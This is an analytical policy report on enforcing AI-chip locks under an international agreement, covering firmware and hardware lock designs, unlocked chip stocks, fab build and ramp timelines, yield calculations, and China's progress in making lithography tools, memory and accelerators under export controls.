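If locks come only with new hardware, the stock of unlocked chips keeps growing while the locks are being developed. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, it would be about four times as large after 18 months and 39 times as large after four years. A firmware update could shorten the wait. Manufacturers already release new versions of firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions.

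Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple operating licence that would work this way. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to build and a more robust version six. In the best case, new chips and those already sold could have it within a year, while a more secure hardware version would follow on new chips in two to four years. Both versions could use the same licences, so regulators would not have to change their approval process when the more secure chips arrived.

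The chip's owner must not be able to go back to the old firmware. Many chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but the old unlocked version is validly signed too. Petrie therefore relies on a counter that can only go up. The update raises the counter, and the chip then won't run any version with a lower number. The chip can also sign a report of its firmware version with its own secret key, so a regulator can confirm the update. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary protections against unsigned and outdated firmware.

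The chip also needs a record of which licences it has used. Petrie suggests storing this in tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, though it may have only tens or hundreds spare. A chip with 20 spare fuses and a five-year life would need licences lasting three months each. With fewer spare fuses, each licence would have to last longer, so chips could keep working for longer after a withdrawal before they locked.

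Existing owners would have little reason to install a lock voluntarily. Petrie proposes that governments require them to install it where they have the power to, or make it a condition of a warranty or of easier access to future chips. An international agreement could make it a condition of membership. These incentives work best on states that still want to import chips, and a government already planning to leave the agreement might refuse.

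If a fraction u of the existing chips received the update, the locked share after *a* years would be

1 − (1 − u) · g^(−a)

With u at 80 per cent, the locked share would start at 80 per cent and reach 92 per cent after a year of purchases growing 2.5 times. The update would make the most difference in a capped stock, which would take four years to reach 80 per cent without it.

But these locks would be weaker. Petrie accepts that they would be vulnerable to physical attack, although the equipment might be expensive and the attack hard to repeat on thousands of chips. A firmware flaw would be another problem. The manufacturer could release a fix, but a state that had left the agreement would have no reason to install it and could exploit the flaw on all its chips at once.

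Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could also issue new firmware without the licence check. Petrie discusses the risk that the key is stolen or misused by a disloyal employee. In an agreement between states, a firmware lock also could not reliably bind the manufacturer's own government. If the US withdrew, it might order Nvidia to sign an unlocked version for American data centres.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes guarding against physical attacks by putting thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block would check authorisation independently, so the design would have no single point of failure. Ansari reports that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area. But the blocks could only go into future chips, so older chips would still depend on firmware.

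### The chips that stay unlocked

Some old chips would never receive a lock, because they lack the necessary security features or their owners refuse the update. Growth reduces these chips' share of the stock but doesn't remove any. A state whose stock is 84 per cent locked after two years of rapid growth could still have every unlocked chip it started with, except the few that had failed. If it wants to train one forbidden model, the number of those chips matters more than their share.

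The training trends that Ansari describes would make this reserve more useful over time. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, but it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. A state that had kept its old chips in many small data centres might eventually be able to use them together.

The unlocked reserves would also be spread very unevenly between countries. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If locks applied only to new chips, the US would start with by far the largest unlocked stock, and other countries might demand that it give some up before they accepted locks on their own chips.

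Members could fit old chips with external security devices. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites an estimate that retrofitting FlexHEG components would take two to four years if the work went smoothly, but warns that such devices would be easier to attack than ones built into the chip. A cheaper policy would be to ban new unlocked designs and wait for the old chips to become uncompetitive, but this would not work on a state under embargo.

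Replacing the old chips would be faster but expensive. Replacing the 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 with B200s, at Epoch AI's price of $37,000 each, would cost about $240 billion. That covers only the chips, and the stock has grown a great deal since. Manufacturing capacity would be less of an obstacle. An industry whose output grows 2.5 times a year produces as much capacity in about nine months as it had sold in all the years before. The world could therefore replace every old chip in that time if it stopped adding to its total computing capacity, though few companies would agree to this. A practical compromise might be to give members new locked chips only in exchange for old ones.

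Members could instead monitor the unlocked chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that verifying the rules on AI development in data centres seems possible within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. One of its schemes would install specialised verification hardware in the data centres and leave the AI chips as they are. This could reveal a forbidden training run while the state was still a member, but it would not increase the lock loss.

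### Switching to domestic chips

The formula can also be used to calculate how quickly the locked share of a state's stock would fall if the state stopped importing locked chips and bought unlocked ones from its own factories. If its purchases kept growing 2.5 times a year, older, imported chips would make up 40 per cent of its stock after one year and 16 per cent after two. With a capped stock, the shares would be 80 and 60 per cent. Rapid growth would therefore reduce the locked share as quickly as it had increased that share.

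The state's factories would have to keep up, though. In the fast case, domestic output has to match the previous year's imports 2.5 times over in the first year, and then grow as quickly again. If domestic chips make up only a fraction d of new purchases, the share of the stock that still comes from abroad after *b* years is

1 − d · (1 − g^(−b))

If half of purchases come from domestic factories and the stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the foreign share of the stock is still 58 per cent after two years and never falls below 50 per cent.

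The imagined state imports 30,000 units a year. If it instead made that many at home for two years and retired 30,000 old locked units over the same period, the locked share of its stock would fall from 90 per cent to 46 per cent (60,000 of 130,000 units). If its factories could make only 10,000 a year and it imported the rest, the locked share would fall only to 77 per cent.

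## How long a fab takes to build and bring to full output

A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to ramp up, according to C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He said this in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), after an analyst asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a fab of his own. TSMC has reason to stress how hard its business is to enter, but several recent projects have taken longer than Wei estimated. His estimate was also for companies that can buy any equipment they want, which a state under embargo cannot do.

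### The stages

The builder first needs a site with plenty of land, little seismic activity, and reliable water and power. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites estimates that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day and that the most advanced ones use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Engineers design the building while officials consider the permits, some of which cover hazardous chemicals and gases. Tom's Hardware has reported that some American projects have spent about two years on permits.

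Contractors then put up the shell, or outer structure, and fit out the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. A large fab can have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 machines, called tools, according to a talk covered by Semiconductor Digest. The speaker was Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. Each tool needs about 50 connections to power, gases and other utilities. The whole project costs over $20 billion, of which only $4 billion to $6 billion is for the building.

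Before tools go in, engineers check that the cleanroom's temperature, pressure and humidity are stable, according to Tom's Hardware. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on the wafers, each arrive in 40 freight containers. Technicians connect and adjust the tools, then qualify the line by running test wafers to confirm that the whole line works. Customers must also qualify their own designs on the new line.

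The first wafers usually contain many faulty chips. Engineers trace the defects to particular tools or steps and correct them, which raises the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). This is slow, because a wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced fab. Meanwhile the company adds tools, so the number of wafers rises along with the yield until the fab reaches its planned output.

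Many of these stages overlap. In Exyte's figures for the United States, construction starts in month 14, although permits and design can continue until month 20. Companies order tools and train staff while the building goes up. A fab can start making wafers once it has one complete set of tools, and install the rest during the ramp. But companies can't install tools until the cleanroom is stable, and engineers can do little to improve a new line's yield until it has processed some wafers.

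### What the construction figures measure

VerWey's data cover 635 fabs on new sites that started production between 1990 and 2020. These fabs took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan averaged 584 days, South Korea 620, Taiwan 654, Europe and the Middle East 690, China 701, the Americas 736 and South-East Asia 781. TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) gives the 736-day figure for the United States, but it is VerWey's average for the whole of the Americas.

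The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs per decade fell from 55 to 22. China's average fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, when it built 95 fabs. Taiwan's rose from 610 days in the 1990s to 703, then fell to 642. Larger fabs do not seem to have taken longer to build, since China's 32 largest averaged 655 days, less than its fabs overall.

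These averages are probably too low for a state that has left an agreement. The sample includes many fabs for older and simpler chips, and it leaves out any project that never reached production. VerWey also points out that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the large advanced fabs in China. China's speed therefore partly reflects what those companies can do there, and they might not build for a state under embargo.

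Exyte estimates that building a fab takes 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* breaks these estimates down into stages. The table compares them with VerWey's averages for the 2010s, converted into months.

| Months | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Exyte: permits and design before construction starts | 6 | 14 |
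| Exyte: construction | 13 | 24 |
| Exyte: total | 19 | 38 |
| VerWey: construction start to production, 2010s | 21 | 30 |
| Exyte's months before construction plus VerWey's average | 27 | 44 |

Exyte counts permits and design, and VerWey does not. That would explain why Exyte's total is higher for the United States, but not why its total for Taiwan is lower than VerWey's average for construction alone. Exyte also stops counting when the fab is able to start wafer production, while VerWey counts until production begins. Installing and qualifying tools could account for the gap of six to eight months between Exyte's construction times and VerWey's. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of fabs, because Exyte draws on its own experience as a builder.

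Adding Exyte's permit and design time to VerWey's averages gives 27 months in Taiwan and 44 in the United States, or roughly two to four years. Neither source includes the time needed to reach full output. In both, a fab counts as finished even if it makes only a few hundred wafers a month and most of the chips on them are faulty.

A government could shorten some of these stages by waiving its own permits and ordering night shifts. Tom's Hardware attributes the slow American pace to permits and to builders not working around the clock. Experience is harder to acquire quickly. Blaschitz said that construction drawings in Taiwan leave out half the detail that Western builders need, because Taiwanese crews do the work every day. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that few American builders have the necessary expertise and that electrical, mechanical and plumbing systems often arrive late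 even when companies order them well in advance. It recommends making parts of the building elsewhere and assembling them on site, but warns that this is hard to get right.

### Recent fabs and their delays

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is the best-documented recent case. In May 2020, TSMC announced that construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024 (TSMC, 2020). The first tools arrived in December 2022 (TSMC, 2022). In July 2023, the company postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. The fab started high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement and two years after the first tools arrived. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab was still ramping up in July 2026.

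TSMC had started building its second Arizona fab by December 2022. It finished the building in 2025 and aims to reach volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That is nearly five years. Chen reports that tools were due to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, so TSMC is allowing about a year from the first tools to volume production, half as long as at the first fab. The company may have become faster with practice, although the schedule is still a target.

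Work on TSMC's third Arizona fab began in April 2025, after the company obtained an air permit, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025). Chen gives September 2027 as the date for the fab's first tools, which leaves 29 months for the building alone. TSMC aims for volume production there by the end of the decade.

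Kumamoto, in Japan, is often held up as the fast counterpart to Arizona. TSMC scheduled the opening ceremony of its first fab there for February 2024, and TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) dates volume production to late 2024, so about ten months passed between the two. The comparison with Arizona is not quite fair, because this fab makes older types of chip, such as image sensors. A better comparison will be the second Kumamoto fab. TSMC had started building it by January 2026, and Focus Taiwan reports that it will make chips on the company's advanced 3 nm process from 2028. (Names like "3 nm" and "N3" identify a generation of manufacturing technology, and no part of the chip need be that size.)

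The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists the reasons that companies and officials gave for delays to subsidised American fabs. The table also includes Intel's original target, taken from TrendForce.

| Fab | First production target | Later date | Main reasons given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | Late 2024, after a postponement to 2025 | Shortage of skilled installers |
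| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Uncertain subsidies |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025, as announced in December 2023 | Wait for subsidies |
| Intel, Ohio | 2025 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Labour and supply shortages, environmental review |

Intel's delay is the longest, but it is poor evidence of how quickly anyone could build a fab. Intel first moved the opening to the end of 2026 and then, in February 2025, to 2030. A few months later, the company said it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. A government replacing lost imports would not wait for customers, and it could pay for the whole fab itself. TSMC also changed its pace in response to demand, bringing the second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027 when orders for AI chips grew.

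Labour and equipment shortages would affect such a government more. TSMC planned to bring in workers from Taiwan to ease its labour shortage in Arizona, and after a dispute with local unions it reached an agreement that reportedly allowed some specialists to come. A state under embargo might have no such workers to bring in. Micron, which based its new schedule partly on TSMC's experience in Arizona, started work in January 2026 and expects to open its fab more than four and a half years later.

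### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a fab can make in a year is

12 · W · N · Y

where W is the number of wafers it processes each month, N is the number of complete chips that fit on a wafer, and Y is the yield.

TSMC originally planned for 20,000 wafers a month at its first Arizona fab. This is fairly modest compared with the average the OECD gives for advanced logic fabs, which is 72,000 8-inch wafers a month, or about 32,000 of the 12-inch wafers that such fabs use.

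A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 88 chips of 800 square millimetres each, which is close to the size of the H100's processor. But rectangular chips leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer, so only about 60 complete ones fit. The fab therefore starts 14.4 million chips a year.

How many of them work depends on their size. If defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that escape them all is

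Y = e^(−A·D)

An 800-square-millimetre chip has eight times the area of a typical small, 100-square-millimetre chip, so at the same defect rate it has eight times as many defects on average. The defect rates in the next table are illustrative.

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a small chip | Yield of an accelerator chip | Accelerator chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 2.9 million |
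| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 6.5 million |
| 0.06 | 94% | 62% | 8.9 million |

A fab can thus get a high yield of phone chips and still have to throw away most of its accelerators. Actual losses are smaller than the formula implies, because designers include spare processing units on the chip and can switch off a few faulty ones.

Output rises steeply during the ramp because the number of wafers and the yield increase together. A fab that processes a quarter of its planned wafers in its first year, with a 20 per cent yield, makes about 730,000 accelerator chips that year. At full volume and a 62 per cent yield, it makes twelve times as many a year.

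These numbers far exceed the needs of the imagined state, which imported 30,000 H100-equivalents a year. Even at a 20 per cent yield, it could make that many from about 200 wafers a month, or 1 per cent of the fab's capacity, so a pilot line would be enough. The date of the first usable chips therefore matters much more to a small state than the date of full output. A state that wanted a million H100-equivalents a year would need about 6,900 wafers a month at the low yield and 2,200 at the high one, so it would have to wait for at least part of the ramp.

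The calculation assumes that a domestic chip performs as well as an H100. If the state could make chips only on an older process, and each chip did a third as much work, it would need three times as many wafers. It would also need high-bandwidth memory and a way to package it with the processor, and for some states these could be scarcer than wafers.

### Copying a process or developing one

When TSMC built its first fab in Arizona, it was already making chips of the same generation in Taiwan. Its engineers knew the order of the steps, the settings of each tool and the likely causes of defects. Volume production in Arizona started in 2024, and TSMC's annual report for that year described the fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. A company that copies its own process can apparently avoid much of the low-yield period in the table above, though it still has to install the tools and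 increase the number of wafers it processes.

A state may not need a new building. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, and a state with a suitable fab for civilian chips could do something similar. A state with an empty cleanroom could go straight to installing tools and, judging by the two Arizona fabs, might then reach volume production in one to two years.

Developing a new process takes longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. A14 is the generation after TSMC's current 2 nm process, and the company plans to start volume production in 2028. In July 2026, test memory circuits made with A14 already had a yield of close to 90 per cent. Much of the work on defects therefore takes place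 on development lines before a production fab opens, and a newcomer would have to build such a line first.

Even TSMC takes a few years to bring a new process generation into wide use. Its 2 nm process entered high-volume production at the end of 2025 and brought in 3 per cent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its 3 nm process started production in late 2022. TSMC put that process's share at 18 per cent in 2024, and it had reached 30 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. These shares also depend on prices and demand and cover several fabs, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly any one fab increases output.

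A company can develop a process and build the fab for it at the same time. If the two overlap completely,

time to full output = max(development, construction) + ramp

Wei's figure of five to seven years includes one to two years for the ramp to full output, which leaves about four to five years for development and construction. Construction takes only two to three years, so development must determine how long this stage takes. Building the fab faster would then save no time.

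No comparable estimate exists for a newcomer. If it took 50% longer than TSMC to develop a process, it would need six to seven and a half years to reach volume production and seven to nine and a half to reach full output. It might be faster if it aimed for an older process, because other companies have already shown which methods work and it could try to hire people who have used them. It might also be slower, because it would start without the staff and tools that TSMC carries over from one generation to the next.

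| Starting point | Years to volume production | Years to full output |
|---|---|---|
| Known process, cleanroom already built | 1–2 | 2–4 |
| Known process, new fab | 2–5 | 3–7 |
| New process, leading company | 4–5 | 5–7 |
| New process, newcomer | 6–8 | 7–10 |

For a known process in a new fab, the low figures are Wei's and the high ones come from Arizona, with two years added for the ramp. The newcomer's figures are the least certain because they depend on a guess about development time. The imagined state would be a newcomer, since it has never made accelerators. Its needs are small, so it could stop at a pilot line and avoid most of the ramp, but it would still have to develop the process. All four rows assume that foreign suppliers deliver and maintain the tools, so the figures are closer to minimums for a state under embargo.

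## Lithography tools, memory and packaging: the case of China since 2022

A state with a finished fab building still needs lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging lines, design software, spare parts and people who can repair the tools before it can make accelerators. A few companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany supply most of these at the leading edge. The remaining members of an agreement could refuse to sell a departing state the means of making chips as well as the chips. China has faced a partial refusal since October 2022, when the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Its experience is the closest thing to a real test of how quickly a large state can replace such suppliers.

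### What a fab needs besides a building

A lithography machine projects the pattern of one circuit layer from a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive photoresist. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nanometres, and the best of them, immersion machines, keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which requires a very different design. The light comes from tin plasma, mirrors replace lenses, and the exposure takes place in a vacuum (TrendForce, 2025).

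A fab without EUV can print fine patterns by multipatterning, which splits one layer's pattern into several coarser ones and exposes them in turn. An immersion machine that prints 28 nm-class features in a single exposure can reach 7 nm this way, and in theory 5 nm. But each extra exposure takes machine time, so each machine processes fewer wafers. Each exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and alignment errors reduce the number of working chips per wafer.

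ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of EUV machines for volume production. It also has 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion machines, and Nikon of Japan has the rest. Copying ASML's machines would also mean copying the work of its suppliers, such as the German companies Zeiss, which supplies the optics, and Trumpf, which supplies the lasers. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on a network of 5,100 companies, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (AI Futures Project and The Substrate, June 2026). Photoresist is a separate weak point for China, whose companies hold under 1 per cent of the market for the immersion type, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

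Between exposures, other tools deposit thin films on the wafer, etch the pattern into them and measure the result. The main foreign suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the US and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

The finished processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips thinned, stacked and wired together vertically. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's supply. A packaging plant sets the HBM stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of very fine wires, because an ordinary circuit board could not carry data between them fast enough. A fault at this stage can waste a good processor and several good memory stacks. TSMC leads in this kind of packaging, but packaging is also one of China's strengths, because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to firms like JCET, Tongfu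 and Huatian for decades.

Engineers also need software to arrange billions of transistors, check that signals will arrive on time and produce the patterns for the masks. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens supply most of it. A state with working copies could probably keep designing chips for some time after an embargo, but it would have to adapt the software to new manufacturing processes without the suppliers' help.

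### How China's situation differs from a withdrawal

The US and its allies have never cut China off completely. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In mid-2026, however, Chinese fabs could still import an ASML immersion machine, the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. Controls on HBM came only in December 2024, and Chinese companies built up a large stock before the controls took effect.

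Finished chips also kept reaching China. The US approved limited exports of Nvidia's less powerful H20, while Chinese regulators told companies not to buy it, according to IFP, an American think tank. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to allow sales of the H200, the strongest AI chip it had yet approved for China. Chinese pressure was part of the reason. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* cites the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the US had to resume Nvidia sales to restart Chinese rare earth shipments. A state leaving an AI agreement could bargain its way out of an embargo in the same way if it controlled something the other members needed.

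China's existing accelerators also had no locks, so its companies could keep training models on them while the country built up its own production.

For these reasons, China's output since 2022 probably overstates what a state under a full embargo could achieve. Most states would also start much further behind, without China's chipmakers, toolmakers or money. China spent $49.5 billion on fab equipment in 2024 alone. But a full embargo would also have forced Chinese fabs to work with domestic machines, which they had little reason to do while they could buy better ones from ASML.

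### What China could make after four years

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes its advanced chips on ASML immersion machines with multipatterning. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's 2026 study of whether Huawei could catch up with Nvidia. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by about 20 per cent, but Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. TSMC started making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm ones.

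SMIC does not publish its yields. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) put them below 50 per cent for 7 nm chips, against 90 per cent at TSMC, though they note that the figure depends on the chip's design. SMIC's yields may have improved since the paper was written in July 2025.

Huawei's designs also suggest that yield is a problem. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies (separate pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of them reportedly came from TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to lose fewer to defects. To show the effect of size, it assumes a 70 per cent yield for one of Huawei's phone chips, which measures 137 square millimetres. By the yield formula in the previous section,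 that means 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and

400 mm² die: e^(−4.00 × 0.26) ≈ 35%

665 mm² die: e^(−6.65 × 0.26) ≈ 18%

At that defect rate, Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer by using the smaller dies. But the resulting chip is less powerful, and the Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100.

Memory limits Huawei's production even more than processors do. China's largest memory manufacturer, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was starting only 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best. In 2026, CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply Huawei with enough HBM for about 240,000 accelerators.

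Huawei will nevertheless make about 1.5 million accelerators this year, by Epoch AI's median estimate, up from 800,000 in 2025. It is using several kinds of memory to do so. The units in the table are Epoch AI's. The last column converts them to H100-equivalents using the chips' rated speeds, and its total is slightly below Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000.

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
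|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The stock of foreign HBM should run out this year. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would fall to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, three-quarters of it from chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR. The 950PR suits the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's prompt, because that stage involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. It is less suited to writing the answer, which requires the chip to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

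Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of that. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output by then. Huawei's share is higher, about 3 per cent, when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of inference.

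These ratios are useful for judging whether China can win a race against the US, but they matter less for a state that only wants to train one forbidden model. Epoch AI also has an optimistic case for 2030 in which China's memory makers expand beyond what analysts expect and use 30 per cent of their wafers for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is still far behind Nvidia, but about as much as the world bought between the start of 2022 and September 2025.

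However, H100-equivalents overstate how useful Huawei's chips are, because they measure rated speed. Developers get more work out of each Nvidia chip because Nvidia's programming software is more mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. A state under embargo could not switch back and would have to fix the software. That might take months, though its engineers would learn faster if everyone in the country used the same chips.

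### China's share of the world's computing capacity

Epoch AI has published several estimates of China's position, and they differ mostly because they count different things.

| Epoch AI's measure | China's share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by mainland customers |
| Capacity acquired since 2022 | About 10% of the world | Imports in customs records, plus chips made in China |
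| Huawei's production in 2026 | Under 4% of Nvidia's | New chips from one company on each side |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate of China's ownership share, 5 per cent, but leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of all the computing capacity in China, and adding it would raise China's share to about 8 per cent. The 10 per cent figure from October 2026 may already include some smuggled chips, since Chinese customs recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded leaving.

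None of these figures includes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally allow. The remaining members of an agreement could end such rentals in a day, so it makes sense to exclude them when estimating the capacity a state would have after withdrawing.

China's share of the chips in the first row has fallen because the rest of the world bought more, although Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's largest source of new computing power. China's capacity is also less concentrated than America's. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This makes a single large training run harder, unless engineers can spread it over several sites.

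### Keeping imported tools running

All of China's advanced chips still depend on ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). These machines need regular maintenance and new parts. ASML had about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines in China around 2023, and TechPowerUp reported that the company ran 16 offices and 12 warehouses there.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would target this dependence. It would ban sales of immersion machines to the Chinese chipmakers SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, Hua Hong and YMTC, and bar anyone from servicing the machines they already have. The Netherlands and Japan would get 150 days to adopt matching rules. Members of both houses introduced the bill in April 2026, and it had not become law by August.

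Under a servicing ban, a fab would have to repair its machines without the manufacturer's help, much like the owner of unlocked chips under an embargo. Chinese fabs have prepared for this by hiring independent engineers and keeping older ASML machines running with grey-market parts. They could also strip some machines to repair others. But a lithography machine that still runs may slowly lose its alignment, and multipatterning tolerates very little error, so yields on the most advanced chips would probably fall first.

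This means that D(t), the state's domestic production in the exit-cost formula, might not rise steadily after a withdrawal. If a state withdrew with a working fab that used foreign tools, its output might be highest in the first year or two and then decline until domestic tools arrived. An agreement whose members were expected to have their own fabs would therefore need toolmakers to stop servicing a withdrawing state's fabs, as well as chipmakers to stop exporting to it.

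China has become less dependent on foreign suppliers for other kinds of tools. Its fabs bought 35 per cent of their equipment from Chinese companies in 2025, up from about 10 per cent in 2022. The share was over 40 per cent in etching and film deposition and 25 per cent in measurement. It was lowest in lithography, at 18 per cent, and most of those machines were for older chips or packaging. Since the end of 2025, fabs that add capacity have had to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. Even so, in March 2026 senior figures in the Chinese industry, including a co-founder of SMIC, described the country's toolmakers as "small, fragmented, and weak".

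### When China could make its own immersion machines

The AI Futures Project forecast counts Chinese lithography machines towards its milestones only once they are in large-scale commercial use, so a machine that has only produced light or a handful of test chips does not qualify. For DUV, the immersion machines must be capable of making 7 nm chips, and for EUV, the machines must be capable of making chips of 5 nm or better.

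The forecast applies ASML's history to China in two ways. The first uses the age of the whole industry, which took 30 years to get from the first experimental DUV machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's leading lithography company, began in 2002, so the same interval ends in 2032. The second counts the 27 years from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991 to 2018. SMEE sold its first comparable machine in 2011, so that interval ends in 2038.

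The other approach starts from the best Chinese machine, a 28 nm prototype that Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei, had by 2025. The forecast compares it to ASML's products of 2007. After 2007, ASML took eight years to sell a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took eleven to produce 7 nm chips in volume. Adding these periods to 2025 gives 2033 for a Chinese machine capable of 7 nm and 2036 for volume production.

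The industry took 23 years to get from the founding of an American EUV research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. China's effort could be dated from 2015, when a government plan made EUV a goal, or from about 2021, when serious development began. China's 2025 prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped 12 to 14 years before TSMC's 5 nm chips.

| Method | Immersion DUV, 7 nm chips | EUV, 5 nm chips |
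|---|---|---|
| Age of the industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Best current machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

From these ranges, the AI Futures Project takes the mid-2030s as its starting point for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. The ranges understate the real uncertainty because they reflect only different choices of start and end date, and every estimate assumes that China moves at exactly ASML's pace.

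China could be faster because it knows which methods worked. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin. China has also hired former ASML engineers, taken apart imported machines and stolen trade secrets. Its government pays for work that ASML's suppliers would do only if they saw a market, and American Affairs (2026) describes domestic chipmaking equipment as Beijing's top priority in industrial policy. AI may also help, particularly with software and simulation, although engineers would still have to run many physical experiments. The AI Futures Project treats this as a large uncertainty and does not quantify it.

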